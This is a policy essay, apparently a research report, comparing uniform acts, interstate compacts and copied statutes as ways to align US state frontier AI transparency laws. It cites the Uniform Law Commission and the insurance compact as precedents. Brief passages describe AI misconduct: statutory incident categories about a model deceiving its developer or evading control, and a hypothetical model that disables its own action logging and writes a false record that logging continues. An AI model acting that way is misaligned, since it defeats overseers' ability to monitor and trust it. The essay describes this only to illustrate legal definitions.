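# Uniform acts, interstate compacts and copied statutes as ways to align US state laws on frontier AI transparency

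## What the state frontier AI laws require, and what it would mean for them to agree

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and only a few companies can afford to train them. Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws aimed at the catastrophic risks of these models. The laws require developers to publish how they manage those risks and to report serious incidents to the state. Congress has not passed a law that replaces them.

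Developers release the same models across the whole country, so one state's law affects how they work everywhere. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a client note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the three laws a de facto national compliance standard. That description holds only while the laws agree, and nothing obliges the states to keep them consistent. States have established ways to align their laws without Congress. They can enact a uniform act drafted for all of them, join a binding compact, or copy each other's statutes.

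### What SB 53 requires

California's law came first, and the other two follow its structure. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and convened a working group to propose an alternative. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench bad policy, while waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore leaves the design of safety practices to the companies and requires them to disclose evidence that the government can check.

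California's SB 53, archived in full as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines two categories of developer. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the total, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work into stages. The heavier duties apply only to *large frontier developers*, which, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

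Most of these duties depend on the term *catastrophic risk*. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to be of a listed kind:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
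- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot that gives one person dangerous medical advice falls outside this definition, and so does a hiring tool that discriminates.

Each large developer must write a *frontier AI framework*, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model is dangerously capable, the mitigations it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the risks from models it uses only internally. SB 53 does not prescribe what those approaches should be. The California Assembly Committee on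 Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators shortly before the bill became law, calls this "a very light-touch approach". The framework has legal force because a company that breaks a commitment it has published in it violates state law. The legal burden therefore varies between companies, and those with stricter frameworks have more to comply with. A developer can revise its framework, but it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change.

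Developers must publish a *transparency report* by the time they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every report must give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can put all this in the "system card" or "model card" they release with a model. They can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

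Incident reports go to the state, and California's public-records law does not reach them. The Office of Emergency Services receives them. SB 53 lists four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury
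- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category covers events that have not yet harmed anyone. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights but had not yet used them, the theft would not be a reportable incident.

A frontier developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify, large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

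The whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents; other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. A developer may not use a contract to stop a covered employee from disclosing a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or retaliate against one who does. The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

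Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation, and the penalty clause covers only large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they face no civil penalty under that clause if they fail to. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments to the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

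### Where the laws stand in December 2026

New York followed within three months. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it, as IAPP's *The new frontier* recounts. The amendment brought the act much closer to SB 53. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In Illinois, Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The Illinois act also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. As of December 2026,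 only California's law is in effect.

Only California, New York and Illinois appear to have enacted such a law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*, published in late October 2026, lists the same three. A map caption in MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* adds New Jersey, but this looks like a mistake, since the article counts Illinois as the third state after California and New York.

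Massachusetts is the closest to joining them. In August, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) described its proposal as the most stringent of any state's. It would require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk, whereas Illinois's auditors will check whether a company has complied with its legal duties. The state Senate passed the measure in July as part of an economic development bill, but the House version leaves it out. House and Senate negotiators were still working on the bill in early December, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). The bill lapses if they do not finish by 5 January 2027. A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, was not close to final approval in mid-2026, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic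 and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

Congress could override the state laws by statute, which is called preemption, but it has not done so. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported in June that federal AI legislation had stalled while the states went ahead. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court (CSIS). But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the three laws stand unless a court or Congress removes them.

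### Three routes to agreement

The California and Illinois statutes both stop cities in those states from adding their own rules on frontier AI. A state has no such power over other states, so states that want matching laws need each legislature to pass one.

The Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers appointed by the states, drafts *uniform acts* for every state to enact in the same words. Each legislature can adopt the draft, change it or ignore it. The best-known example is the Uniform Commercial Code, which the Commission produced with the American Law Institute. Because of the Code, sales of goods follow much the same rules in Ohio as in Oregon.

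An *interstate compact* is an agreement between states that each member enacts as a statute. It binds the members like a contract, so no member can change the terms on its own. Many compacts create a joint commission to run them. Under the Nurse Licensure Compact, for example, a nurse who holds a multistate licence from one member state can practise in the others.

Legislators can also *copy* a law that another state has passed or a published model bill. Nobody has to organise this. In 2002 California passed the first state law requiring companies to tell people about breaches of their personal data. Other states used it as a model, and by 2018 all fifty had a breach law of some kind.

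New York and Illinois copied from California's SB 53. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thinks the three laws look like "an intentionally coordinated set", though they aren't based on a uniform act or compact. OpenAI has endorsed the pattern as the basis for a de facto national standard and, according to MultiState, calls it "reverse federalism".

### Four senses of agreement

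State laws can agree in several senses: they may use the same wording, one filing may satisfy them all, agencies and courts may interpret them the same way, and they may change together. Each kind of agreement requires more than a shared approach. CSIS compared nine frontier AI frameworks, including state bills, a European code of practice and voluntary company commitments. It found that all of them call for a published safety framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation, but that they differ in which models and harms they cover.

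The three enacted laws have similar wording. SB 53, New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* all define a critical safety incident in the same terms, down to the phrase about "deceptive techniques". Most claims that the state laws already agree are based on this kind of similarity.

The number of separate filings may matter more to a company's compliance staff. The ten framework topics match across the California, New York and Illinois laws, so one carefully written framework on one website can probably serve all three states. Incident reports are harder, because a developer has to report the same event to the Office of Emergency Services in California, a new office within the Department of Financial Services in New York, and both the emergency management agency and the Attorney General in Illinois. All three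 laws let a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal reporting regime that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter. None of them lets a developer meet that duty with a report filed in another state.

**Interpretation.** Agencies decide what they expect companies to report, attorneys general decide which cases to bring, and each state's highest court has the final say on what that state's statutes mean. A California ruling on the meaning of "loss of control" would not bind a court in New York or Illinois, although judges there might find it persuasive. Reasonable people could also disagree about what "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" means.

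Laws that match today can differ after the next legislative session. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. The department must consider similar thresholds in federal rules and international standards, but the list of factors does not mention other states' laws. The New York and Illinois agencies will make their own recommendations, starting in 2028 and 2029.

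States can enact identical laws and still require different things of developers if their agencies interpret the text differently. Suppose two states, East and West, both adopt SB 53's definition of an incident and its 15-day reporting deadline. During routine coding work inside the company, a developer's model switches off part of the software that logs its actions and enters a false record that the logging is still running. Engineers notice the same afternoon, and nobody is harmed. East's agency has issued guidance that any deception of this kind demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, so the company must report the incident there. West's agency interprets the same words as requiring a realistic path to mass casualties, so the company doesn't have to report it there.

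Suppose West adopts East's reading. The company still has to file twice, because East takes reports through a web portal that asks for technical logs, while West uses a form with different questions. A shared portal would solve this, even if the two laws were worded differently. For example, if East allowed 15 days and West only 72 hours, one report sent within 72 hours could satisfy both.

Suppose finally that the states have the same text, interpret it the same way and share a reporting portal. A year later someone steals a model's weights, and West's legislature responds by making all such thefts reportable, whether or not anyone has been hurt. East's legislature is out of session until the following January, so the two states now define reportable incidents differently, and companies using the portal have to specify which state's law each report is meant to satisfy.

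## The case for a uniform act drafted by the Uniform Law Commission

New York and Illinois based their frontier AI laws on a text that California's legislature wrote for California. If California amends SB 53, the other two will have to decide whether to follow a change in which they had no say. With a uniform act, all three would work from a text written for every state by the Uniform Law Commission, which gives each state a vote.

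The Uniform Law Commission has drafted uniform state laws since 1892. Its members are more than 350 practising lawyers, judges, law professors and lawyer-legislators, according to a notice from the Uniform Law Commission (2026). They receive no salary for the work. Virginia's commissioners call it "a genuine coalition of state interests" in a report to the state's General Assembly. No governor or company owns its drafts, which could matter to a legislator in Texas or Ohio who would rather not copy California.

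Although most commissioners are not experts in machine learning, they are experts in writing statutes, and careful drafting would help here. A drafting committee would have time to consider whether SB 53's gap on stolen model weights is deliberate and what "materially increased catastrophic risk" should cover. Most state legislatures lack the time and staff to do this. Kobayashi reports in *The non-uniformity of uniform laws* that states with fewer legislative resources tend to adopt more of the Commission's proposals, perhaps because they rely on it for drafting.

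### From proposal to statute

Commissioners, the Commission's committees, and outside groups and individuals can all propose subjects, according to the Uniform Law Commission's *New Project Criteria*. A Scope and Program Committee assigns one of its members to each proposal and then advises the Executive Committee on whether to take it further.

The usual next step is a study committee, which considers whether the states need an act and would pass one, but does not draft it. The study normally takes a year or less, and the committee typically does not meet in person. Its report must describe existing state law and recent state and federal bills, estimate the chances of enactment, and give the main counterarguments and any dissenting members' views. The Commission deliberately starts more studies than it can use, and its guidance suggests 12 to 15 a year so that the best five or six can go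 on to drafting.

A drafting committee consists of commissioners, who work on the text with a reporter, usually a law professor. Advisors and observers also take part. For a frontier AI act, the observers might come from Anthropic, a safety nonprofit or California's Office of Emergency Services. Observers can also attend the annual meeting. The Uniform Law Commission's *Annual Meeting 2026* lists a fee of $600 for the whole conference or $300 for a single act. Everyone else can watch the general session by livestream but can't take part remotely.

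The full Commission meets for about a week each July. Commissioners read each draft line by line, then debate and amend it. They generally consider an act over two years, according to the Nebraska commissioners' report to the Nebraska Legislature (2025), so lawyers who did not write the draft review it publicly and at length. Commissioners take the final vote by state near the end of a meeting. An act needs the votes of at least 20 states, according to the Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026).

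Approval by the Commission does not change the law in any state. The commissioners then try to persuade their own legislatures to enact the text, which often starts to change at this stage. Stradley Ronon's *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting* (2026), a note from the law firm of the Commission's president, describes the uniform acts pending in Pennsylvania in the summer of 2026. An act that lets people pass on real estate at death without probate needed an amendment because the state's revenue department wanted an exception for transfer tax. An act on default judgments against consumer debtors would probably need "certain non-uniform changes" to satisfy a legal aid group. A third act, which would make police record interrogations electronically, had little chance of passing soon because a police union and some district attorneys opposed it.

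A legislature can make such changes without other states' consent, as soon as the year after it passes the act. APHSA's *Comparison Uniform Law Interstate Compact* (2024), a guide from an association of state human-services agencies, points out that uniform acts are not contracts between states, even if every state passes one in the same form.

### Uniform acts and model acts

The Commission labels its acts "uniform" or "model". It calls an act "uniform" if it has good reason to expect many jurisdictions to enact it and if having the same provisions everywhere is a principal objective (Uniform Law Commission, *What is a Uniform Act?*). It calls an act "model" if uniformity is desirable but not the main aim, or if the act can achieve most of its purpose even where states adopt only parts of it (Uniform Law Commission, *What is a Model Act?*). The Executive Committee chooses the label, usually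 shortly before the act is final.

Kobayashi reports that fewer states adopt model acts than uniform acts. The "model" label may not be the cause, since the Commission gives it to acts it already expects fewer states to adopt.

A frontier AI act could easily end up as a model act rather than a uniform one, because three states have passed frontier laws and it would be hard to promise the Executive Committee that dozens more will. But a model act encourages states to choose which provisions to adopt, and this route is meant to prevent that.

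### Comments, and the clause on uniform interpretation

Uniform acts come with two tools for getting states to read the same words in the same way, and SB 53 has neither.

The first is an official comment on each provision, explaining the provision's purpose and how the drafters meant it to work. If a uniform frontier AI act kept SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, the comment on it could settle the case of the disabled logging software that the imaginary states East and West disagreed about.

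The second tool is a clause in the act that requires courts interpreting it to consider the need to promote uniformity among the states that have enacted it. A judge in Illinois should therefore look at how courts in California and New York have interpreted the same words.

Elinson and Sitkoff (2022), in *When a Statute Comes With a User Manual*, argue that the uniformity clause also gives the official comments legal weight. Many American judges are textualists, who interpret a statute from its enacted words and generally refuse to consult legislative history, such as committee reports. Official comments resemble legislative history, but Elinson and Sitkoff say textualists should still consult them. The legislature enacted the uniformity clause as part of the statute, they argue, and a court can't follow it without consulting the explanation that every enacting state shares. On their account,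 the comments are persuasive but not binding, and they carry less weight the more a legislature edits the text, because heavy editing suggests it wanted something different. If California passed a uniform frontier act but kept its own definitions, the comments on the uniform act's definitions would carry little weight there.

Courts often cite other states' decisions on the Uniform Commercial Code, but the uniformity clause only requires them to *consider* uniformity, and a court can still rule differently if its state has a strong policy on the issue. California and Illinois, two of the three frontier states, both enacted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, and both versions let courts forbid "actual or threatened misappropriation". In 1995, in PepsiCo v. Redmond, a federal appeals court applying the Illinois act temporarily barred a former PepsiCo manager from taking a job at Quaker Oats, on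 the theory that anyone in that job would inevitably use PepsiCo's secrets. In 2002, in Whyte v. Schlage Lock, a California appeals court rejected that theory because California strongly protects people's freedom to change employers, even though California's version of the act contains the uniformity clause.

The clause may do less for frontier AI than it does for commercial law. Millions of commercial contracts produce a steady supply of lawsuits, and judges develop a shared reading over time. SB 53 covers few companies, and only one official can sue them for penalties, so courts might not interpret its incident definition for years. In the meantime, state agencies will interpret it through their guidance and forms, but the standard clause doesn't mention agencies. A uniform frontier AI act could extend the clause to agencies and attorneys general.

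### How widely states adopt the acts

The Commission's most successful acts are law almost everywhere. Every state has enacted the Uniform Commercial Code, although Louisiana left out its article on sales. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which gives electronic records and signatures the same force as paper ones, is law in 49 states. According to the Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees* (2025), 52 jurisdictions, including territories, have adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act of 1979. Stradley Ronon notes that a 1983 act on gifts and transfers to minors is law in all 50 states.

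New York is the only state that has not enacted the electronic transactions act, and as of mid-2025 it had not enacted the trade secrets act either. Two acts are a small sample, but New York would be one of the most important states for a frontier AI act, and it has kept its own law before when nearly every other state adopted the Commission's.

Congress also gave states a reason to pass the electronic transactions act without changing its wording. A 2000 federal law set national rules for electronic signatures, but states that wanted to keep control of the subject could displace those rules by enacting the Commission's act in its approved form. States have no similar incentive today to pass a uniform act on frontier AI.

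These acts are the Commission's best results, so they are weak evidence of how a typical act fares. The Commission has produced more than 200 acts and says that states have enacted them "thousands of times". That total doesn't show how many of the acts most states have enacted. If all 53 jurisdictions with commissioners had enacted 200 acts, there would be 10,600 enactments, so "thousands" could mean that the average act was enacted in ten jurisdictions or in forty.

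Adoption varies widely among uniform acts. Between 1906 and 1947, 34 states adopted the Uniform Sales Act, an early attempt to unify sales law (Smythe, *Why Was the Uniform Sales Act Adopted in Some States*). The first uniform act on limited liability companies had what Kobayashi calls a "sparse enactment record". Two acts on information technology did worse. Only Virginia and Maryland passed the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, and states copied one another's laws instead of adopting the Uniform Personal Data Protection Act.

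For frontier AI, though, a uniform act's success would depend less on how many states passed it than on whether California, New York and Illinois did. A state with no frontier AI law adds no conflicting requirements. If only five states passed the act but those three were among them, developers would face one text. If 30 other states passed it and those three kept their own statutes, the act would be a fourth version to comply with. To adopt it, each of the three would have to replace a law it has only just passed.

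### Which subjects suit a uniform act

Uniformity saves people from learning and following many different laws, but it also stops states from trying different rules to see which work. In *An Economic Analysis of Uniform State Laws*, Ribstein and Kobayashi (1996) examined which of the Commission's proposals states adopted. They found that states mostly choose well, adopting the proposals for which the benefits of uniformity seem to outweigh the drawbacks. But they also concluded that the Commission proposes many acts on subjects where uniformity isn't worth having, and that its influence gets some of those acts passed.

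Kobayashi's later article sets out the test behind these findings. Uniformity is worth having when several states' laws might apply to the same conduct, when it is hard to predict which one will, and when the people affected can't easily choose one by contract. Torts are an example, as are everyday sales, where negotiating over which state's law applies would cost more than it saved. Uniformity is worth much less for large or long-term contracts, because the parties can name the state whose law they want.

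Frontier AI transparency meets most of this test. Several states' laws apply to each release, and a developer can't avoid them by contract because it owes its transparency duties to the public and to state agencies.

The case for a uniform act is weaker when it comes to uncertainty. A developer doesn't have to guess which state's frontier law will apply, because they all do, and it can often satisfy all of them by meeting the strictest. Differences between the laws then add paperwork and legal fees, but only for a few very large companies. A uniform act would therefore save far less than the Uniform Commercial Code, which affects nearly every business in the country. It would save more if many more states passed laws, or if two states imposed requirements that a company could not meet at the same time.

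There is also a good argument for letting states experiment, since nobody yet knows which rules reduce the risk of catastrophe. In *State Regulation of Electronic Commerce*, Ribstein and Kobayashi (2001) defended state-by-state regulation of internet business against the common view that states should act only through uniform laws. CSIS describes the states as laboratories for AI legislation and finds that stricter bills have mostly failed to pass, while modest ones that follow existing industry practice have become law.

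The laboratory comparison only partly fits AI audits, however. When states try different speed limits, researchers can compare the accidents on their roads. Illinois's audits will cover the same companies and models that Californians use, so researchers will have no unaudited group for comparison. The other states can still learn whether audits are workable, what they cost and what the auditors find.

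A uniform act makes most sense for the parts of these laws where there is little to learn from differences between states, such as definitions, deadlines and the contents of an incident report. It could leave states free to keep experimenting with audits and penalties. The Commission already drafts acts that allow this kind of variation. For example, its drafting committee on deed fraud is working on a set of measures that "could provide options for states to adopt".

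The Uniform Law Commission has also worked on duplicate filings. Its *ULC 2024 Annual Meeting Highlights* (2024) records the approval of the Uniform Antitrust Pre-Merger Notification Act. Companies planning a large merger already have to notify the federal antitrust agencies. Under the act, they send the same filing to a state's attorney general, who can share it in confidence with attorneys general in other states that have passed the act. A frontier AI act could let agencies share confidential incident reports in much the same way. It would be harder to draft because it would have to create its own form, while the merger act relies on an existing federal one.

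Even where uniformity is worth having, the states may not need the Commission to get it. In *Evolution and Spontaneous Uniformity*, Kobayashi and Ribstein (1996) studied the statutes on limited liability companies, which states had passed one by one with nobody directing them, and found significant uniformity on the points where its benefits outweighed its costs. The Commission produced its own act only after most states had legislated, and few of them switched to it. Kobayashi's later article argues that the Commission's process may undermine uniformity. Linarelli (2003) accepts the critics' economic methods but argues that those methods support unifying the law under certain conditions.

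I take the company statutes to be the most worrying precedent for a frontier act.

The Commission would again be acting after states had passed their own laws. It would have one advantage this time, because only three states have a frontier AI statute to give up.

### What the Commission has done on AI

The Commission's only project directly about AI is a study committee on the Use of Artificial Intelligence by State Government, announced in September 2023. According to the committee's charge, as reproduced by CDIA, a trade association for credit bureaus and similar companies, the committee is to study whether states need an act on procurement, audits, disclosure of a tool's capabilities, bias, and appeals when agencies use AI to deliver services.

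The Uniform Law Commission's *Survey of the Legal Landscape on the Government Use of AI* (2024), a memo for the committee, sorted existing laws and bills into procurement, procedural safeguards such as impact assessments, and rules for particular settings such as schools and elections. It covered an Arizona law on chatbots for public services and an Alaska bill that would require agencies to get consent before collecting sensitive data for an AI system. It did not discuss what companies training the most capable models should disclose.

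The study does not seem to have led to a draft. In April 2026 the Uniform Law Commission's *Study Committees* still listed the committee, more than two and a half years into a stage that normally takes a year or less. It also lists committees on neural data, children's online safety, and the protection of people's names, images and likenesses. All touch on AI, but none deals with frontier developers.

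As of its July 2026 meeting, the Uniform Law Commission appears to have had no project on frontier AI transparency at any stage. None of the drafts at that meeting or in its *ULC 2025 Annual Meeting Highlights* (2025) was about AI. The seven new committees it announced in February 2026 cover subjects including deed fraud, the ownership of pets after divorce, and whether shops must accept cash.

The Uniform Law Commission is willing to take on technology. Its 2017 annual report described a new Technology Committee to vet a growing number of proposals, along with projects on virtual currency, drones and automated vehicles. In 2022 it amended the Uniform Commercial Code to deal with digital assets. The American Law Institute, its frequent partner, is also working on AI, though the Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* concerns who pays after AI causes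 harm.

Frontier AI meets two of the Commission's criteria for choosing subjects, because the states need better law on it and an act could help shape a new field. But the criteria also count against subjects whose political controversy would hold an act back. A study published by the Wisconsin Legislature (2021) quotes the Commission's policy of generally avoiding subjects on which an act is unlikely to pass widely "because of political differences among the states". State AI regulation is now a national political fight, and the federal government has set up a task force to challenge it in court.

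The criteria also include whether federal law is likely to preempt an act. Years of drafting would be wasted if Congress replaced the state laws just as the Commission finished. A federal law that set standards but left state law in place would be easier to handle, because a uniform act could copy the federal-equivalence provisions of the three existing statutes, which Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes.

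These doubts are a stronger argument against a drafting committee than against a study. A study takes few resources by the Commission's standards, and under its guidance, uncertainty about uniformity in an emerging field "should not preclude a decision to study a topic". A commissioner from California, New York or Illinois could propose a study, as could a developer or a safety group.

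## The case for an interstate compact with a joint commission

A state legislature can amend a uniform act on its own but not an interstate compact, because a compact is also a contract among its members.

A compact can also create a joint commission with its own staff. For frontier AI, the commission could receive each developer's incident reports and decide for all member states which events count as incidents. A uniform act would normally leave both jobs to each state's own agency.

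States give up some control when they join a compact, and many are wary of doing so. A compact on insurance has kept nearly every state to a common text for almost twenty years, while a compact on business taxes turned out not to bind its members. The results differed mostly because of how the two compacts were written.

### How states form a compact, and when Congress has to agree

Drafters write the text of a compact, state legislatures enact it, and it takes effect once enough states have joined. The Multistate Tax Compact, which covers how states tax companies that operate in more than one state, took effect in August 1967, after seven states had enacted it. Other states joined later by enacting the same text.

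The Constitution's Compact Clause forbids states to enter into "any Agreement or Compact with another State" without the consent of Congress. Since *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), the courts have not read the clause literally, which would require Congress to approve even minor arrangements between states.

In that case, Virginia wanted to undo the boundary it had agreed on with Tennessee in 1803. It argued that the agreement was void because Congress had never consented, but the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Stephen Field wrote that Massachusetts would hardly need Congress's permission to arrange with New York to ship its World's Fair exhibits along the Erie Canal. He concluded that the clause covers only combinations "tending to the increase of political power in the states" that might encroach on federal supremacy. He added that Congress can consent afterwards or by implication,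 and that it had done so here by treating the line as the boundary when it drew court and election districts.

Field's test became the basis for the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States Steel Corp. v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978). Several large companies facing audits by the commission that the tax compact had created argued that the compact was invalid because Congress had not approved it. Its supporters had sought consent through a dozen bills between 1966 and 1973, but Congress had passed none of them.

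The Court upheld the compact anyway, by seven votes to two. States could already do separately everything the compact let them do. The commission's rules had no force in a state until that state adopted them, and any state could leave at any time. The Court accepted that states acting together might have more bargaining power over companies, but said the test concerns their power relative to the federal government. A compact does not need Congress's consent merely because it has many members or a permanent commission.

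States might want Congress's consent even when they don't need it, because approval makes a compact federal law as well as a contract. The compact then overrides conflicting state laws, and its meaning becomes a federal question. If Congress approved a frontier AI compact, the U.S. Supreme Court could settle what "loss of control" means in every member state, which no court can do for three separate state statutes.

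### How states leave

Compacts can set their own rules for leaving, which vary widely. Some let a member withdraw by repealing its statute. The Delaware River Basin Compact allows a member to end it unilaterally only after 100 years. The Snake River Compact stays in force until both legislatures terminate it and Congress consents.

Some compacts have no terms on withdrawal. The U.S. Supreme Court case *New York v. New Jersey* (2023) concerned one such compact, a 1953 agreement that created a joint commission to fight corruption at the Port of New York. The commission licensed waterfront workers and investigated crime. In 1953 about 70% of those workers were on the New York side, but by 2018 New Jersey estimated that more than 80% of the working hours were on its side. New Jersey had also come to see the commission as a source of overregulation. It passed a law to withdraw, and New York sued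 to stop it.

The Court ruled unanimously for New Jersey. It treated the compact as a contract and applied the usual rule that either party can end a contract that requires ongoing performance and sets no end date. It added that states don't easily give up their sovereignty, and that both states agreed that the compact was never meant to last forever. The rule does not cover compacts that fix boundaries, divide water or transfer property.

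A frontier AI compact would impose continuing obligations with no end date, so a member could leave at will unless the text forbade it. The drafters could require a year's notice or an initial term of several years. But members' freedom to leave was one of the reasons the tax compact did not need Congress's consent, and restricting that freedom would weaken the same argument for an AI compact.

### The insurance compact

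The closest precedent for a joint frontier AI regulator is the Interstate Insurance Product Regulation Compact. It created a commission that writes uniform standards for life insurance, annuities, disability income insurance and long-term care insurance, and reviews new products against them. Insurers that wanted to sell a new policy nationally used to send it to each state's regulator separately. The compact's purposes, listed in Oregon's *ORS 732.820*, include creating a "central clearinghouse" for filings and better coordinating the states' expertise.

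To avoid starting with a handful of small states, the drafters let the commission adopt standards only after 26 states had joined, or enough states to account for more than 40% of premiums nationally. By June 2006, when the commission held a public meeting in Washington, 26 states and Puerto Rico had joined, according to Insurance Journal (2006). Insurers and regulators were then debating whether the federal government should take over some insurance regulation, and some people worried that the compact would just add another bureaucracy.

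An insurer can now file a product once with the commission and, if it is approved, sell it in all the participating states. The Insurance Compact's *2025 Annual Report* counts more than 15,770 approved products between June 2007 and December 2025. Filing them state by state would have taken about 559,600 transactions, or roughly 35 for each product. The commission has a staff of about 20 and has adopted more than 116 uniform standards. Insurers can still choose to file with each state instead.

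Joining costs the states little. The commission covered its 2025 costs with $4 million in fees from insurers. It also collected $3.1 million in state filing fees and passed them on to its members, so they don't lose that revenue. But the commission needed loans to get started. It borrowed from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state regulators' association, from 2007 to 2012, and still owed about $1.5 million at the end of 2025.

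A frontier AI commission would have far fewer companies to charge than the insurance commission does. If it cost as much to run, about $3.6 million a year, and six developers split the bill equally, each would pay $600,000. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue can afford that, but a regulator that relies on only six companies for its income might be reluctant to upset one of them.

The insurance compact also has a way to settle what its standards mean. In August 2026 the commission approved a procedure for reviewing disputes about how a standard applies while a filing is pending. A frontier commission could use a similar procedure to give East and West the same answer on whether the disabled logging software in their example was a reportable incident.

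#### Opt-outs and exceptions

A member state can opt out of one of the compact's standards and keep its own regulation of the product, as Oregon did in 2025 for a kind of annuity whose value depends on a market index. North Dakota joined in 2023 but excluded long-term care insurance. It also has a stay on the compact's disability income standards until May 2027, while it decides whether to ask for an opt-out.

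The commission can also change a standard to keep a member state from opting out. Colorado law and binding court rulings forbid insurers to set rates by sex, which conflicted with the compact's standards for long-term care insurance. According to the Insurance Compact's *Compact Chronicles* (2026), members approved a narrow exception at their August 2026 meeting by the required two-thirds vote, after Colorado's officials argued that it would spare the state from opting out. The American Council of Life Insurers, a trade group, opposed the exception because it would make the rules less uniform.

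Long-term care insurance keeps causing trouble for the interstate insurance compact. South Carolina became the first state to leave the compact because of a dispute over how the commission reviewed rates for these policies, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *North Dakota the 47th jurisdiction to join the interstate insurance compact*. Arizona did not pass a law accepting the long-term care standards until 2025. Independent audits could cause similar disputes in a frontier AI compact, since Illinois requires them and California deliberately dropped them. The insurance compact's experience suggests that an AI compact should let states join without accepting its most disputed part.

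These exceptions make the insurance rules less uniform than they would appear from a list of members. But states create the differences through a known procedure, so other states and companies can anticipate them. A legislature that amends a uniform act or a copied statute doesn't have to tell anyone outside the state.

The commission is much stricter about the text of the compact itself. Florida passed its own version, with changes that included limits on liability for the commission's errors in the state. The commission refused to recognize Florida as a member because of these "material variances", according to Carlton Fields' *Florida Remains a Non-Member of The Interstate Insurance Product Regulation Commission*. The Uniform Law Commission has no equivalent power to turn a state away.

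### Whether the three frontier states join compacts

At the end of 2025 the insurance compact had 48 members: 46 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. Illinois was a member and had a seat on the committee that manages the commission. California, New York, Florida and South Carolina were not members.

Delaware and New York have both considered bills to join the insurance compact (Hilton, 2021, *Delaware, NY, Debate Legislation To Join The Insurance Compact*). Delaware has since joined, but New York had not by the end of 2025.

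The large licensing compacts show a similar pattern. As of early 2025, California, Illinois and New York had not joined the Nurse Licensure Compact, although more than 40 jurisdictions had. Illinois had joined the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact, which gives doctors a faster way to get licences in several states, but California and New York had not. California and Illinois both joined the Multistate Tax Compact and later left it.

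New York has supported compacts with New Jersey that deal with the harbour the two states share. The states created the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey by compact in 1921. They also ran the waterfront commission together for decades, and New York tried in court to preserve it. New York seems much less willing to give a national body authority over a whole industry or profession.

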